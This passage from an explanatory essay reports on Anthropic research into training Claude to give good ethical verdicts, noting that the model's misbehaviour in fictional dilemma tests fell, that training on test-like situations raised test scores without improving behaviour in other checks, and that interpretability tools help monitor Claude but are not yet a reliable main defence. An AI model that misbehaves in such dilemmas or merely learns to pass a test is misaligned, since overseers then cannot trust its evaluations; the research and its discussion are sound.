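There is some experimental evidence that learning to give good verdicts can improve behaviour. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained older versions of its model Claude to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. The model's own misbehaviour in a test of fictional dilemmas then fell almost to zero, although in training it had only advised others. Training on stories about AI systems that behave well and on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped.

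The same experiments show that a test can be misleading. When the researchers trained the model on situations like those in the test, its score improved, but it did no better in separate checks of its behaviour. It had presumably learned what to do in that kind of situation and little else, much as the network in Yudkowsky's story had learned to recognise the weather.

Anthropic's researchers are not confident that the better methods are enough. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey writes that alignment training, which is meant to give a model good values, "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in a narrow range of contexts. The interpretability team studies what happens inside the model and might find signs of bad behaviour there that testing its verdicts would miss. The team's tools already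 help monitor Claude in use, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.
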